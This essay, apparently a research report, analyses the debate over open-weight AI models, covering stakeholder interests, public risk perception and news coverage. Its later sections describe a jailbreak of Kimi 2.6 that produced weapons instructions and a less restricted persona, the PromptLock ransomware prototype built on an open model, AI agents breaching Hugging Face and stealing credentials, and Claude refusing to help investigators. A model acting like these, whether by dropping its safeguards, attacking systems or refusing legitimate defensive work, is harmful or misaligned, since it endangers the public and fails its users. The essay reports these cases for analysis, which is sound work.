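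In October, Jay Clayton, head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, warned that people could use open models for good or "nefarious" purposes once the models were released into the "digital atmosphere" (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*).

By mid-November, officials had still not restricted or penalised Chinese AI companies. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for instance, would have to disclose that its customer service relies on Alibaba's Qwen. The rule might embarrass some companies into switching models, but hackers would not comply with it. The article also notes that a US government website had used an Alibaba model.

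The November elections made new rules more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of both parties were also trying to add stricter controls on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Such controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They could keep a country from training or running very large models, but would do little to stop an attacker who rents a few chips.

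### Who profits from which claim

Anthropic earns its money from closed models and loses customers to free alternatives. Princen runs its sales outside the United States, and he spoke while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Krikorian sees no conspiracy but finds it notable that the loudest safety arguments came when open models became cheap. According to a Mozilla report he cites, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only 4% of the money. However, Amodei gave his warning earlier, in 2023, when open models were much weaker competitors.

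The letter's signatories have interests too. Forlini explains that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large customers, are trying to depend on it less. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, benefits from lower prices. According to the Manhattan Institute, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can host and charge for open models without paying to train them. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models.

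OpenAI has interests on both sides because it sells closed models and has published open ones. Forlini suggests that it also wants to keep the government from deciding which models companies may offer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after signing the letter, but gives no evidence for them. In December, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* accused the top AI companies in general of trying to stop open models. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Google's and OpenAI's signatures, unless the companies take a different position in private.

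A stake in the outcome makes a person's statement weaker evidence, but it does not make the statement false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that open models add serious danger. If a company that profits from the warning would give it 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate only to 54%. If a company that loses money by giving the warning would do so 40% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, its warning should raise the same 50% estimate to 89%.

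Statements that go against a company's interest therefore deserve more weight. Several of them support the claim that a release is permanent, so that claim does not depend on trusting Anthropic. The letter's signatories admit that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. OpenAI admits much the same in the documentation for its own open models, according to Centrum.cz. Reflection AI, which publishes its models by default, says it might withhold one whose severe risks it could not reverse after release (Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026)).

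Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models also goes against his company's interest, as he points out. But the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation that he prefers would hold back the same Chinese competitors. He and the signatories are least reliable on whether attackers or defenders gain more, because each gives the answer that suits their business and neither has measured it. Evidence from people who sell neither kind of model, such as government testers, would be more reliable on this question.

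The leading closed developers want an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute suggests granting it on the condition that they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

### Whether the early warnings were false alarms

The flood of convincing fake news that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not follow when it published the full model. Lambert thinks such fears did not come true because disinformation "had different bottlenecks". People who want to deceive the public can already write lies, and have more trouble getting anyone to read and believe them. But OpenAI's second claim, that researchers would eventually need rules for releasing models, has held up well. Seven years after OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2's weights, Z.ai delayed releasing those of GLM-5.3 for much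 the same reason and with better evidence.

Amodei's 2023 forecast is harder to grade, although it set a time limit of two to three years, which ended in July 2026. In biology, OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss suggested little added capability, and the misuse that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved its own closed models. In cybersecurity, an open model that could build complete exploits appeared about a month after the period ended. Amodei was roughly right about how fast open models would become capable, at least at hacking, but no one has yet measured how much extra harm they have caused.

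One early warning was based on a mistaken prediction about how AI would develop. Alexander says that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to build better systems. Training turned out to require enormous computing power, so people who download a model's weights today can use and modify it, but most cannot build its successor.

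Another warning came true early. Even Lambert says that open image models have already crossed a line by producing fake sexual images of real people.

Past false alarms are a poor reason to discount the next warning, because each warning was about a much stronger model than the last. A false alarm about GPT-2 is very little evidence about GLM-5.3. People who give warnings can also make a mistake, which is to always move the danger to the next model, so that nothing can prove them wrong. A useful warning includes a prediction of what a model will be able to do and by when, as Amodei's did for biology.

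Alexander proposes to wait, because he expects governments to ban open models as soon as criminals use one for a spectacular attack. He would rather accept some billions of dollars in damage than put political effort into a ban that would fail today. Waiting may be tolerable for hacking, because companies can repair their systems afterwards, but a ban passed after an attack would come too late for the victims of a disease made with a model's help. Alexander accepts that risk partly because past bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent.

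## How the press reports the question and what the public believes

Most people hear experts' warnings about open models through the news. In June 2025, Broadband Breakfast wrote of a "common perception" that openness makes AI more dangerous, but it cited no survey. Research on other technologies gives good reason to think people adopt this belief easily, but there is very little direct evidence of how many hold it.

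### What surveys have asked

The most direct survey question dates from September 2023, when the polling company YouGov asked it of 1,118 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. AIPI expected few people to know what a model's weights are, so it simplified the question and accepted some loss of precision.

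The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because voters can oppose a release without thinking open models are more dangerous than closed ones. In the same poll, 71% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and favoured caution, and someone who is wary of all AI may oppose anything that spreads it. AIPI also campaigns for caution. The voters answered more than a year before DeepSeek R1 came out, so they cannot have been thinking of the open models of 2026.

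A year later, TIME reported on another AIPI poll, of 1,040 Americans, and wrote that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave no figure for this. It did report that 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to adversaries such as China. AIPI asked about exports again in January 2025, and Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* gives the same figure from 1,228 respondents.

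Publishing a model's weights makes them available in China too, so these voters should oppose open release if they are consistent. But they may not have made the connection. The 2025 question mentioned open-source models only among the arguments against a ban, which critics said would be hard to enforce without threatening such models (AIPI, 2025).

The polls of 2026 are about AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use them to harm others. Misuse is the usual argument against open models, but people misuse closed models too.

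In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Some of them may have been thinking of robots rather than published weights, as one respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film "Terminator". In June, AIPI (2026) asked voters about government tests of the most advanced models before release. Amodei proposes something similar for both open and closed models.

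No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the public whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones.

Surveys of researchers are not much better. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a 2025 YouCongress online poll of AI experts on whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction. The experts were split. The danger was part of the question, so experts who voted against a ban may still have thought such models very dangerous but doubted that a ban would work.

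*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2. The researchers thought the field should encourage but not require people to share their research. Those who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support a review before publication.

### Dread, novelty and control

In 1987, the psychologist Paul Slovic, who researched why people fear some dangers more than others, described a study in which he and his colleagues had several groups rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, but the League members ranked them 22nd and the students 17th. The experts' judgements closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year, while the other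 groups' judgements also reflected other factors.

Slovic found that most of the characteristics that mattered to people fell into two groups, which *Mapping acceptance* (2024) calls dread risk and unknown risk. People dread a danger when they feel unable to control it, when it could kill many people at once, and when the people it harms are not the people who benefit. A risk counts as unknown when it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both kinds of risk.

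No study seems to have applied Slovic's scales to open models, so what follows is inference. Publishing a powerful model has several of the characteristics that make people afraid. Nobody can undo it, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The harms people cite, such as an engineered virus, are catastrophic. The technology is new, and nobody can see who has downloaded a model or what they are doing with it. A model can also harm people who never used it, for example by helping someone hack their hospital. Much of this is also true of closed models, but people can easily imagine a company switching one off.

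In Slovic's work, control mostly means control by the people at risk. A hospital patient has no control over either kind of model, but a firm that runs an open model has more control than the customer of a closed service. If his findings apply to AI models, bystanders should be more likely than people who run open models to believe that open models are more dangerous.

Those users may also make the opposite mistake. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes how people tend to think a technology is safer the more useful they find it, a pattern researchers have found for nuclear energy, gene technology and other subjects. A programmer who saves thousands of dollars with an open model may judge it safer for that reason alone.

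According to *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015), the public and the media are very likely to discuss risks that score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and the public often underestimates risks that score low on both. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and that familiarity may make it hard for them to think of a closed chatbot as a hacking tool, even though most of the AI-assisted attacks that investigators have documented used closed models.

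The belief may still be true. People may be uneasy about things they cannot undo, but the fact that publishing a model cannot be undone is also a good reason to test it carefully first.

### Faith in secrecy

Many people also assume that a product is safer if its maker keeps the design secret. In a study of secure messaging published in 2017, researchers interviewed 60 people about the apps they used and how they thought attackers might break into them. Fifty-one of them largely believed that security requires obscurity. Seven said that Apple's products were secure because their code was closed, although other researchers had found serious flaws in Apple's iMessage.

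The interviewers also showed participants a scorecard of messaging apps from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Apps earned credit for documenting their design, publishing their code and having outsiders audit it. Most participants counted these against an app, and only three saw an open design as an advantage. Most thought of security as something like a trade secret, which a skilled attacker could defeat after learning how the app worked. Security researchers have held roughly the opposite view since Kerckhoffs.

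Two other findings may matter for open models. Forty participants said people should not trust cheap tools, and open models are usually cheap. Fifty-four relied partly on social cues, such as what a friend or colleague had said about an app, or a newspaper article about it.

The interviews were about messaging apps and took place years before ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated them with questions about AI models. If people think about AI the same way, they would expect an open model to be easier to attack, and so a worse choice for a firm that wants to protect its data. Research on software gives little support to that expectation. The interviews did not cover anything like the other worry, that criminals will use open models against other people.

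### How much a warning changes people's minds

Several experiments have measured whether reading or hearing about the dangers of AI changes people's opinions. None of them dealt with open models.

The largest experiments are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

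The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 0.25-point increase is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. These effects are small, but participants saw only five headlines, and people see far more than that in a year. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

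Longer texts may have more effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe risks, one of which said AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The Bayes factor for the effect on society was about 147,000, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. For safety testing it was about 37. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI.

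The same researchers tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers. It had little or no effect on the other 718 participants. People seem to respond more to a text's claims than to its wording.

The biggest change came at a public event at Harvard, where the audience heard a talk and a discussion about whether AI threatens human existence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. But an audience with a median starting estimate of 50% is hardly typical, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. Hou and colleagues' before-and-after test also lacked a comparison group, so some readers may have given the answers they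 thought the researchers wanted.

A warning about open models might have effects of a similar size, but this is a guess. The people most open to persuasion are presumably those who know least about the subject, and few people know what a model's weights are. *The guarded engagement loop* cites evidence that negatively worded headlines attract more readers, which gives news publishers a financial incentive to emphasise risk.

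### An explainer from CBS

In October 2026, CBS News published an explainer headlined "Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight". The article begins with the biological misuse of Claude, a closed model. CBS fairly points out that Anthropic caught the users because it runs the service, but a hurried reader might think an open model was involved.

The article supports the second half of the headline well. The first half is true if "manipulation" means removing a model's refusals, because anyone with the weights can do that. But the article's longest example is a jailbreak, and jailbreaks also work on closed models. Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, tampered with the instructions that govern how Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 responds and got the model to respond as if it were in a safe test environment. The model then produced instructions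 for making bombs and the nerve agent sarin, and began calling itself "Kairos".

The model would still not help plan a bombing, but it wrote new instructions for an assistant with fewer limits, which it named "Apeiron" and which gave more detailed answers. The process took a week. CBS does not say whether anyone checked that the weapons instructions would work, or whether Mindgard tried the same method on a closed model. Mindgard's founder told CBS that jailbreaks were now common and fairly easy. He was worried because the model kept producing dangerous material without further prompting.

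The example is good evidence that Kimi 2.6 had weak safeguards. It is weaker evidence about openness, because a person with the weights could skip the jailbreak and download a version without refusals. Openness matters more after the jailbreak is discovered, because Moonshot could block it only on its own service.

Later in the article, CBS reports that Hugging Face used open models to investigate a break-in after closed ones had refused to help, and quotes the July letter's argument that defenders need comparable tools. The article is more balanced than its headline, but many people will have seen only the headline.

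### "Catching up" and "trails by a wide margin"

News coverage of the capability gap in the summer of 2026 could easily have confused a careful reader. In July, AISI put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The Decoder's article on the report, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, made them sound very close. Later that month, The Decoder wrote that Kimi K3, a stronger open model than any in the July report, "trails frontier US models by a wide margin". On 9 August, Semafor published *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which covered the same July report.

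The field had not reversed direction twice in a few weeks. The headlines used different measures.

| Headline | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago" (The Decoder) | Open models with older closed ones | 4 to 7 months behind |
| "trails frontier US models by a wide margin" (The Decoder) | Kimi K3 with the best closed models of the day | 32.2% against 76.2% on a test of building exploits |
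| "catching up to the frontier" (Semafor) | The gap in July with the gap in 2025 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |

A gap in months can shrink while the gap in test scores grows. If open models are eight months behind and closed models gain 4 points a month, the open models trail by 32 points. If the delay then falls to five months but closed models gain 10 points a month, the gap grows to 50 points. Both "catching up" and "falling further behind" would then be accurate. Something like this may have happened in 2026, because closed models made unusually large gains in April. In the text of its Kimi K3 article, The Decoder says the new results fit the earlier estimate of 4 to 7 months.

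The headlines also left out details relevant to judging danger. The July article's full headline adds that open models achieved this "at a fraction of the cost". But the four-month figure came from GLM-5.2, which cost about half as much as its closed rival in the simulated network attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model with the very low prices, was further behind. Semafor's headline omits that the finding was only about cybersecurity.

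Semafor's item also warns that open models could make dangerous abilities more accessible. Its one example of actual misuse is a New York Times report on Boko Haram militants in Nigeria who use AI to plan attacks, and Semafor notes in brackets that this AI is "mostly closed". Like the CBS article, it illustrates a concern about open models with an example that mainly involves closed ones, partly because misuse of closed models is easier to discover.

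### PromptLock, the first AI ransomware

On 26 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. PromptLock sent prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI had published three weeks earlier. The model generated small programs that searched the victim's files, copied some of them and encrypted them. These programs could differ slightly each time, which would make them harder for antivirus software to recognise.

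This seemed to be what critics of open models had predicted. The attackers did not need an OpenAI account, and OpenAI could neither see the requests nor block them. News sites around the world repeated the claim that this was the first AI ransomware.

ESET had found the files on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious programs for antivirus companies to examine. It had not seen PromptLock in any attack, and it said from the start that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. A function for destroying files seemed incomplete, and the Bitcoin address for the ransom appeared to belong to Bitcoin's anonymous inventor.

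About a week later, it emerged that researchers at New York University's engineering school had built the program to study how such an attack might work, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. They called it Ransomware 3.0 and said it would not work outside their laboratory. ESET updated its announcement but still said it had found the first known example of AI-powered ransomware.

Calling PromptLock ransomware is defensible if the word means a kind of program rather than a crime. PromptLock shows that by August 2025 a small open model could write the parts of a ransomware attack, but it isn't evidence that criminals were using open models that way. Readers who saw the first headlines and missed the correction would have wrongly remembered it as a real attack.

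A similar claim followed in July 2026, when the security company Sysdig described what it believed was the first real ransomware attack carried out by an AI agent without human help. Sysdig named the agent Jadepuffer. Forlini (2026) reports Sysdig's claim in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* but does not say which model the attackers used. If Sysdig is right, this was an actual attack, but it is not evidence about open models until someone identifies the model.

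### Errors that favour open models

Coverage of the break-in at Hugging Face contains mistakes in the other direction. Forlini's article appeared in Fortune on 20 July, a day before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It says that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 "to detect the attack and understand its scope". In fact, Hugging Face's monitoring system detected the attack, and GLM-5.2 helped analyse it afterwards.

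People also began to draw lessons from the attack before anyone knew who was behind it. In the same article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the company probably caught the attack before the humans behind it became involved, and that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails". David Sacks had argued online that the case gave Americans no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models do freely. The next day, it emerged that no criminals were involved. Defenders still needed a model that would answer them, but the case now also showed what capable American models can do with their safeguards turned down.

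The Decoder wrote that Hugging Face "fended off" the attack, but the agents had stolen credentials and reached internal datasets before the company removed them.

A Cato Institute post defending open models blames the wrong company for a serious break-in. It cites the time "when Claude 'attacked' Hugging Face's open-weight models", but the agents were OpenAI's, as OpenAI had admitted months earlier. The author may have been thinking of Claude's refusal to help with the investigation. The mistake does little to weaken Cato's argument, since Claude is also a closed model.

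The same post cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached more than 90% of closed models' capabilities. Cato presents this as good news for customers. Such averages can hide large differences, and six months later Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the best closed models at building exploits. Where the 90% figure holds, it also weakens a common reassurance that open models are too far behind to be much use to an attacker.
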